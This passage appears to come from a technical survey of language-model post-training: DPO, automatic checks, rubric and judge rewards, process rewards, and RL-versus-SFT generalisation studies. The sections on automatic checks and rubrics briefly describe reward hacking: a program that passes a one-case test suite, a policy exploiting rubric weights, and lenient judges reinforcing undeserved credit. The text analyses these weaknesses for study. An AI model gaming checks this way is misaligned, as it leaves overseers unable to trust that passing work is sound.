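where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\rho(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred output and halved that of the rejected one. The expression in brackets is then 0.139 and the loss is 0.626.

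Each update raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the models in Rafailov and colleagues' tests could degenerate.

On the Reddit task, the language model GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. These experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

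DPO needs the same human input as a reward model. It saves computation by learning from a fixed set of outputs, but the policy therefore never explores new outputs during training. Researchers disagree about whether training a reward model is worth the extra computation.

### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can judge the model's output. The simplest check compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. For code, a test suite runs the model's code on chosen inputs and checks the output. For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the ones before. The checker doesn't need a sample proof, so people only have to supply the statement to prove.

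Even comparing answers takes some care, because a strict comparison would reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model finds the relevant value in the response, and a program compares it with the correct one, using different rules for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image. The language model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reporting the one in the response.

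The format of the question also matters, because a blind guess among four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time. Yu and colleagues rewrote some of their multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

Automatic checks usually take little effort to run, so most of the work is in preparing good problems, answers and tests. Using these checks also means assuming that any output that passes is good. If a test suite for a sorting program contains only one list, a program that always prints that list in sorted order will pass. A proof checker prevents this kind of false pass within the proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

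### Rubrics and judge models

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, describe three features that many useful open-ended tasks share: no program can check their overall quality, an answer has to meet several requirements at once, and many different answers are valid. For such tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

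$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Matching a reference answer is the special case with one criterion.

One question in their training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Three of the criteria are:

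- recommending a dose of about 150 milliequivalents (weight 5)
- explaining why it is safer to correct only part of the problem at first (weight 4)
- showing the calculation of the full deficit, which is 780 milliequivalents (weight 3)

With only these three criteria, an answer that gives the right dose and the calculation but no explanation would score (5 + 3) / 12, or 0.67. An answer with the explanation and the calculation but no dose would score (4 + 3) / 12, or 0.58. The second answer scores nearly as much even though it omits what the question asked for, and a policy can learn to exploit this weakness.

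Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, takes a weighted average of a final-answer check and a rubric score. It lists serious faults as separate criteria, and if the judge finds one, the response gets no credit for either part. Yu and colleagues check each criterion with a program where possible and with a judge model otherwise.

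Someone has to write the criteria. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues instead had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question, guided by a reference answer. Other developers train a model to write rubrics, but *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that this moves the bottleneck to the preference labels, correctness signals or human annotations that the rubric writer learns from.

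The judge also has to apply the criteria correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of a panel of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were giving credit where the panel did not, and RL reinforces responses that receive undeserved credit.

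A rubric can also become less useful during training. Tian and colleagues note that a policy learns some criteria faster than others, and that a criterion no longer distinguishes between answers once they all meet it. Under GRPO, such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

### Rubric rewards in medicine, science and writing

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. SFT on expert answers gave a score of 20.4%. RL with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric gave 23.9%. With rubrics, the scores were:

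| Who wrote the rubrics | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A language model, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| A language model, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The reference answers account for most of the difference between the two model-written sets of criteria, so expert knowledge helped even when no expert wrote the criteria. This may also explain why physicians had no advantage here, while *ConRub-Med* (2026), on medical questions, cites a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics.

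HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which favors models trained on rubrics. But Gunjal and colleagues also tested their models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubric training improved results there by up to 7% in relative terms over training on the judge's overall ratings.

By 2026, researchers were using rubric rewards for many more kinds of task. RubricHub, a public dataset that *RISE-RL* (2026) uses for training, covers writing, health, chat, science and instruction following. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares SFT with rubric-based RL in four fields, training a separate model for each. Its results for Qwen3-4B were:

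| Test | Untrained | SFT | Rubric RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench (writing) | 49.2 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Creative-v3 (writing) | 27.9 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Arena-Hard (dialogue) | 12.9 | 21.6 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 26.1 | 35.1 | 31.9 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 65.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.1 | 36.0 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 51.8 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Average | 39.2 | 45.0 | 45.6 |

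The averages for SFT and RL are almost equal, as they were for a model with twice as many parameters. SFT did better on HealthBench, the reverse of what Gunjal and colleagues found. The demonstrations most likely explain these results. The SFT models here learned from answers released with RubricHub, whose method, according to *ConRub-Med*, includes using rubrics to select among sampled answers. If so, the demonstrations already contained much of what the rubrics reward.

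The gains in writing seem real, because two judge models given no rubric preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every pair. In medicine, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers, even though training had raised the rubric score.

Large projects often use several sources of reward in turn. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model with automatic checks for reasoning and code, a rubric judge for following instructions, tests and rule-based checks for several agent tasks, and finally a judge of overall preference. The team broadly put the rewards that are hardest to game first. It commissioned no new human annotation but relied heavily on public datasets, so other people had already done much of the work of choosing problems and defining success.

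### Outcome and process rewards

An outcome reward scores only the finished output. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored only complete summaries. A process reward scores the intermediate steps.

The difference matters when an answer and its reasoning don't match. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks and makes the method more likely to be used again. It also gives nothing to a solution with nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth, whereas a process reward could credit the nine steps and penalise only the last.

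People can score each step of a solution, but a ten-step solution then needs ten judgements instead of one. Gunjal and colleagues likewise describe step-level supervision as denser but expensive to annotate. A program can instead estimate the scores by continuing the solution several times from each step and counting how often the continuations reach the right answer. If six out of eight continuations succeed after the second step but only one out of eight after the third, the third step probably contains a mistake. This method needs no human labels beyond the reference answer, but running eight continuations from each of ten steps adds 80 rollouts per solution.

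Process rewards also assume that the work divides into steps that can each be judged as they appear, which is truer of algebra than of essays. Even in mathematics, a model may try one approach, abandon it and switch to a better one. A strict marker would penalise the failed attempt even if it helped the model find the solution.

Rubrics can provide some of the same information with less work. The criterion requiring the bicarbonate calculation rewards part of the reasoning as well as the final dose, and the judge can check it by reading the finished answer once.

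## What can reinforcement learning add if the reward comes from the same data?

In practice, RL with a reward model trained on human comparisons often does better than DPO, which trains the policy directly on the same comparisons. This is surprising because the RL uses no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

### The information argument

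A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the puzzle precise. Let $W$ be the thing we want to learn about, such as people's preferences, let $X$ be the data we collected, and let $Y$ be anything we compute from $X$. Then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, no chart of a survey's results can reveal more about the population than the survey answers do. Training a reward model is a computation on the comparisons, and so is scoring new outputs with it. Each step can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any.

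### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues call a method offline if it trains on a fixed dataset, as DPO does, and online if it trains on new outputs from the model. They prove that under ideal conditions both kinds produce the same policy.

The proof relies on the fact that any policy can also act as a reward model, with $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ as its score. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that a network can represent, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reward models. The main assumption is that the two sets can express the same scores:

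$$\mathcal{R} = \{\log \pi(y \mid x) : \pi \in \Pi\}$$

Offline training picks the policy $\hat\pi_{\text{off}}$ whose scores best fit the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. Online training picks the reward model $\hat r$ that best fits the same comparisons, then finds the policy $\hat\pi_{\text{on}}$ that maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy. If both methods find the exact optimum, then $\hat\pi_{\text{on}} = \hat\pi_{\text{off}}$.

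Both methods search the same set of scores for the best fit to the same data, so they must find the same scores, and $\hat r = \log \hat\pi_{\text{off}}$. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives each output a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which equals $\hat\pi_{\text{off}}$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and people prefer A 80% of the time. Offline training gives A a probability of 0.8. A reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln 4, or 1.39, and RL turns this difference back into a probability for A of $e^{1.39} / (e^{1.39} + 1)$, or 0.8.

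Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO and RL with a KL penalty. The equality can fail if the two sets differ. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case in which RL with a learned reward outperforms DPO and another in which DPO does better.

### The experiment on summaries

To compare the two routes in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. They started with SFT, then used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways. Offline DPO trained the policy on them directly. For online DPO, they did the following:

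1. Train a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model.
2. Sample 25 summaries of each post from the policy.
3. Score the summaries with the reward model, and pair the best with the worst.
4. Train the policy on these new pairs with the DPO loss and the same settings as before.

This is a single round of sampling instead of the continuous sampling of PPO or GRPO, but it means that only the training pairs differ between the two methods. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones:

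| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 percentage points at both sizes when the two started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. The reward model even improved policies that had already trained on all the comparisons. Online training also did better on the training objective itself, which combines fit to the human data with a KL penalty, so the gains don't seem to come from a bias in GPT-4o's judgments.

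### Explanations that fell short

Online methods may do better because they keep the policy closer to the reference model. An offline method uses only the outputs in its dataset, so it may not detect drift on other outputs. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. However, when earlier researchers added a KL penalty based on fresh samples to DPO, the gap did not completely close. All the runs in the table also used the same form of regularisation.

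Another possibility is that redundant examples make the search for a good policy easier, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve even if the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, the team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. Win rates barely changed, rising from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. But the original samples could still have made the search easier.

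Variety in the human comparisons can't explain most of the gain from online DPO. Those comparisons covered summaries from many different models, and reward models might benefit more than policies from such variety. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's summaries alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO on this dataset scored 56.8%, and a further round of online DPO raised the score to 65.2%, nearly as large a gain as with the varied data.

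The same test gives some support to the idea that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, an explanation Swamy and colleagues reject. When the offline data came from the SFT model's own summaries, online DPO starting from the SFT model scored 58.8%, 2 points more than offline DPO. With the original data, the difference was 6.4 points. Swamy and colleagues find the smaller difference unsurprising, since both methods were now learning from the same kind of samples. But if online DPO's whole advantage came from a simpler reward model, that should have helped here too.

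They argue against on-policy samples mainly on theoretical grounds. The samples' scores come from the old data, and one could in principle calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling. That calculation isn't feasible in a real training run, which may need samples to reveal the current policy's faults. The Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* makes a similar case against SFT.

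Finally, reward models may generalise better. On held-out comparisons, the smaller reward model assigned the human choice an average probability of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for a DPO policy used as a reward model. Reward models were also better at picking the best of several new summaries. Swamy and colleagues agree that this difference is real, but it still needs an explanation, because both models started from the same network and learned from the same comparisons.

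### A puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check

They favour an explanation called the generation-verification gap. One example is a puzzle that gives a map of 20 towns, with roads between some of them, and asks for a round trip that visits every town exactly once (a Hamiltonian cycle). There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. Unless P = NP, an open question in computer science, no method can solve every large puzzle of this kind quickly. But a proposed trip is easy to check, because it only has to include every town once and follow a road on each of its 20 legs.

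Suppose that a dataset pairs a valid trip with an invalid one for each of many maps. A reward model can fit the data by learning the checking rule, which is the same for every map. A policy has a harder task, because it writes the trip one town at a time and must choose a next town that still leaves a way to finish. For a partial output $s$ and a possible next token $a$, the score that the best policy needs is

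$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

The sum covers every way of completing the output, while the reward model only has to score one finished output. This is why a policy and a reward model can be equally expressive but not equally easy to learn. Taking the logarithm of a policy's probabilities gives a reward, but getting a policy from a reward requires solving an RL problem.

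Learning the reward first also narrows the search for a policy. A policy could fit the comparisons by, for example, favoring certain starting towns, because the valid trips in the dataset happen to start there. If the reward model has learned the checking rule, that policy will score badly on other maps, and RL will train the model away from it.

Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be the set of simple reward models, and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the set of policies that are optimal for at least one of them. RL on a simple reward model can only produce policies in $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$, while offline training searches the full policy class $\Pi$. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would reach the same policy as RL if it searched only $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$, but they know of no practical way to restrict the search without first learning a reward model.

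The case is less clear for summaries than for maps, but some evidence suggests that summaries are easier to judge than to write. When reward models of different sizes were used to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, one much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, while making the policy larger improved the results.

### Removing the gap

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

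In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries. Planning ahead hardly matters with so few tokens, so producing a good summary should be about as easy as recognising one. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points compared with 9.6 for full summaries.

The other task made judging harder. The team replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A perfect judge would need that hidden summary, and a model that had it could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

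Both results match the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A reward model without access to the hidden summary may be too inaccurate to help. Two-word summaries can't vary much, so the best and worst of the policy's 25 samples may be similar.

The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy directly. When the team trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, online DPO's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. This doesn't contradict the prediction, but testing it would take far more comparisons than the team had.

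### Does learning to judge require learning to produce?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used Hamiltonian cycles to test part of this reasoning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell valid cycles from invalid ones. As an ordinary reward model, it ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly. When they used the policy's own log-probabilities as the score, as DPO does, the model ranked 99.3% correctly, but it didn't generate a single valid cycle.

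They also prove that a policy can rank answers correctly while remaining very unlikely to produce a correct one. Suppose valid cycles have a total probability of 10⁻¹² before training, and every valid cycle must score at least $\delta$ higher than every invalid one. The policy can meet this requirement while raising the total by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta$ is 2, the total need not exceed 7.4 × 10⁻¹².

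This is a problem for the claim that DPO policies rank answers less accurately than reward models because a policy has to learn something as complex as producing good answers. Razin and colleagues think the cause is that log-probabilities depend too much on particular words. They trained models to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement, then paraphrased all eight. Ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the log-probability scores were right only about 2% of the time. That dependence on wording could give reward models an advantage even on tasks with no generation-verification gap.

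The argument about narrowing the search is less affected. The policy in the cycle experiment fitted the comparisons almost perfectly and still couldn't solve the puzzle, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a good policy. RL would probably have failed here too, because a policy that never produces a valid cycle gives it nothing to reinforce.

Learning what counts as correct, instead of copying a demonstrator, has firmer theoretical support. Suppose 100 questions have 10 correct answers each. A single rule can specify all the correct answers, but a demonstrator might use any selection of them, so there are 1,023 possible selections per question and 1,023¹⁰⁰ in total. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that imitation by maximum likelihood can fail when the set of possible rules is small but the set of possible demonstrators is not. With perfect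 demonstrations, the error of the paper's own method shrinks in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible rules and $m$ is the number of demonstrations. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a similar theorem for experts who solve a task in different ways. With 100 times as much data, the bound on a verifier's error falls to a hundredth of its original value, while an imitating policy's error falls only to about a tenth.

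Joshi and colleagues assume a small set of rules, and their method isn't RL. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size, so neither has the advantage of fewer possible functions. Swamy and colleagues' explanation therefore also depends on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Many experiments support this assumption, but researchers disagree about why it is true.

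### What computation can add

The data processing inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information, which weakens the information argument. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess from the rules alone. The rules and the training program are short and contain all the information in the classical sense, but nobody could have worked out AlphaZero's strategies from them without running the program.

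To measure the difference, they trained language models to predict the result of applying a fixed rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells. The starting row determines the result, so the result contains no new information in the classical sense. With one rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With another, the results looked random and the models made no progress. With a third, they kept improving as they used more computation.

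RL on a learned reward can be useful in the same way. The reward model already determines which policy is best, and RL searches for that policy. But RL can't correct the reward model. If the comparisons led it to score long summaries too highly, generating more summaries won't reveal the mistake.

### When the reward is an outside check

An outside check can supply information that the training data lack. In an example from RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a Fibonacci function must return 55 for the tenth number. If a policy writes a new version of the function, running this test shows whether it passes, a result that no comparison in a fixed dataset could have recorded.

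Someone with unlimited computing power could have worked out the result of a test like this in advance, so the check mainly saves computation. But even they would learn something new from the outcome of a laboratory experiment or a customer's report that a repair worked. In either case, the policy can learn from results that offline training on the original dataset would never use.

The equivalence between RL and maximum likelihood also does not always hold. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, observe that RL with right-or-wrong rewards does not maximise the likelihood of correct rollouts. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer to a prompt, RL maximises the average of $p$, while maximum likelihood maximises the average of $\log p$. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard prompt therefore improves the RL objective as much as raising it from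 0.50 to 0.51 on an easier one. The first change raises $\log p$ by 0.69 and the second by only 0.02, so RL puts much less weight on the hardest prompts than maximum likelihood does.

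## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

The popular slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" conflates three questions: how well a model learns the task it trains on, whether the training helps with new tasks, and whether the model keeps its old abilities. The evidence that RL does better is weakest for the trained task, disputed for new tasks, and strongest for keeping old abilities.

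### The experiments behind the slogan

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model sees four cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It was trained to move using compass directions such as "northeast" and tested on relative directions such as "slightly right".

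The visual inputs also differed between training and testing. The model was trained on black cards and tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in other cities.

Every run started from a model that had already gone through some SFT. One branch continued with SFT, and the other used PPO with the same amount of computation. During RL, the model received a verifier's comments on each answer and could try again several times. These are the scores under the changed conditions:

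| What changed in the test | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved results in every row, while SFT made them worse. But RL gained only about 3 points on the changed card values, and those gains depended on the repeated attempts. With equal computation, RL improved the text score by 5.99 points with ten attempts per problem and by 0.48 with one.

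RL also depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped the first round of SFT, none of their RL runs on the card game improved, because the model's responses were rambling and the verifier couldn't extract an answer to score. When they started from a model with too much SFT, RL couldn't restore its performance under the changed rule.

### Right moves in the wrong words

The 1.3% in the table is odd because the starting model chose the right move 80.8% of the time with the new direction words. Further SFT must have removed an ability the model already had.

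Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained Llama and Qwen models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts required other symbols, such as the numbers 1 to 4. Success on this test rose briefly during SFT and then usually fell to almost zero.

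The team then built a fake test, in which the prompt gave the new commands but the scorer accepted only the old ones. The models succeeded on fake Sokoban about as often as on the original puzzles. They could still solve Sokoban, but they ignored the instructions and answered with the old commands.

The training prompts had never varied, so nothing in the data showed that the instructions mattered. When Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in each example and defined those words in the prompt, SFT models handled unseen commands much better. Their success rate on the fake test fell sharply, as it should have. Varying the card values had the same effect.

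This explains why SFT failed but not why RL succeeded, since Chu and colleagues' RL runs also used a single rule throughout training. A likely reason is that RL changed the model less. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the models followed the new instructions well at first but lost this ability as SFT continued. The results behind the slogan may therefore reflect forgetting during SFT as much as transfer from RL.

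New command words are a fairly mild test of transfer. On larger Sokoban grids, two-box puzzles and five-card games, SFT on answers alone did much worse. SFT on demonstrations with written-out reasoning did far better, and combined with varied prompts it matched or beat RL. These demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had first trained on the same tasks with RL.

### Learning the trained task

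SFT can usually match RL on the trained task if good demonstrations are available. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems. RL raised its average score on five maths tests from 42.7 to 50.9. SFT on one correct answer per problem raised it to 50.3 when the answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and to 51.3 when they came from the RL-trained model.

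One exception is the version of GeneralPoints that showed the cards as images, where SFT never matched RL, even after Chu and colleagues tried ten more configurations. They suspect that SFT mainly trained the model on the reasoning, which makes up most of each demonstration, and too little on the few tokens that name the cards. The summarisation and InstructGPT experiments also favoured RL, although their RL models had learned from extra human judgements.

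The evidence that SFT keeps up comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers and from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

### Transfer after longer training

Some studies may have found that SFT fails to transfer because they stopped training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long, checked solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but had improved little on some other tests and got worse on others, as earlier studies had found. When the team continued for eight passes, scores on several tests outside maths dipped, then recovered and ended above those of the original model.

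They also varied the training data:

| Training data | AIME 2024 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath (lower-quality solutions) | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
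| A simple arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the arithmetic game raised the science score by 9 points, even though the game contains no science. Ren and colleagues think the model transfers ways of working, such as checking a result or backtracking when an approach fails. Training on lower-quality solutions made the model worse at almost everything, including maths.

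Model size also mattered in the experiments, which covered models from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. With the same data, the weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without picking up their useful habits.

These results refute the idea that SFT can only memorise. They compare SFT with the untrained model, though, so they don't show whether RL on the same problems would have transferred better.

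### Matching the amount of data

Hou and colleagues made that comparison directly by running their maths-trained models on 12 tests of general reasoning, in areas such as science, medicine, planning and everyday physical knowledge. RL on maths raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one answer per problem produced a lower average than RL.

But RL had sampled eight rollouts per problem, so it had used far more data. The team therefore built larger SFT datasets with the same total number of rollouts as RL, about 138,000:

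| Who wrote the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | About 138,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| The best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With the larger dataset, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers caught up with RL. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but this is weak evidence that it is better. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead is about one standard error of the difference, and the team didn't repeat the training with different random seeds.

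The large dataset contained 98,641 rollouts with incorrect final answers and only 39,623 with correct ones, and SFT imitated them all. Training on the correct ones alone brought SFT close to RL, and adding the incorrect ones closed the remaining gap. Many of the incorrect rollouts apparently contained mostly sound reasoning, since two judge models rated the intermediate steps as correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of the samples they were given. Replacing about 10,000 incorrect rollouts with new correct ones gave a score of 43.4, which was no improvement.

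The extra data helped because it was new, not only because it meant more training. When the team repeated a smaller set of rollouts with a similar amount of computation, the general reasoning score was lower. Ren and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. With the number of training updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on the science test, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Their solutions were long and came from a different model, so they were probably harder to learn in one pass than rollouts from a model closely related to the one being trained.

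Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help by including rarer ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each rollout, which produced a list of 138. With one rollout per problem from the RL-trained model, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times, and with eight rollouts, 132 did. A model trained without the rarer methods used them successfully 40 times on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 108 times for the model trained on the full range. This supports their explanation, although the counts don't measure how much the rarer methods contribute to the overall score.

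### What the reasoning average measures

About four-fifths of RL's 10-point gain came from three of the 12 tests. The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, where RL raised the score from 9.2 to 45.7. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing should score about 10. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1 on this test.

A model that does so much worse than chance is probably giving answers in a form that the scorer can't read. The same model scored 0.8 on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the test. Without these two tests, the averages for the small datasets look quite different:

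| Training | All 12 tests | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, the RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained and 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

On the other ten tests, SFT with one answer per problem came within 0.2 points of RL. Much of SFT's apparent weakness in reasoning may therefore be a weakness in presenting answers, which still matters to users but is a narrower problem than a failure to generalise.

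### Where the best demonstrations came from

The RL-trained model generated 70% of the best small dataset and 90% of the best large one, so SFT caught up by imitating a model that RL had already improved. With 138,000 rollouts from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT gained only 2.9 points over the original model, compared with 10 for RL.

The source of the SFT data mattered less for a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base. With this model, RL scored 42.5, SFT on Qwen3-14B's rollouts scored 39.7, and SFT on an equal mixture scored 42.6.

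The comparison is good evidence that the supervised loss doesn't prevent a model from learning general skills, and that the choice of training outputs matters more. It is much weaker evidence that developers can do without RL, because RL produced most of the outputs that worked best. Lin and colleagues' demonstrations with reasoning and Ren and colleagues' solutions also came from models that had gone through RL.

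RL may also generalise better because of the problems it selects for training. GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward, so it effectively trains on problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection, and narrows the gap between SFT and RL on vision-language models by filtering the SFT data.

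### Keeping old abilities

*RL's Razor* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. As RL models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. SFT models reached similar scores on the new task, but their scores on the unrelated tests fell much more, especially after training on maths.

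The team looked for a measurement that would predict the damage. The best one was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi$ is the model afterwards. It measures how far the model has moved on the new task's prompts, so it requires no data from old tasks. The order of the two models is the reverse of that in the usual KL penalty.

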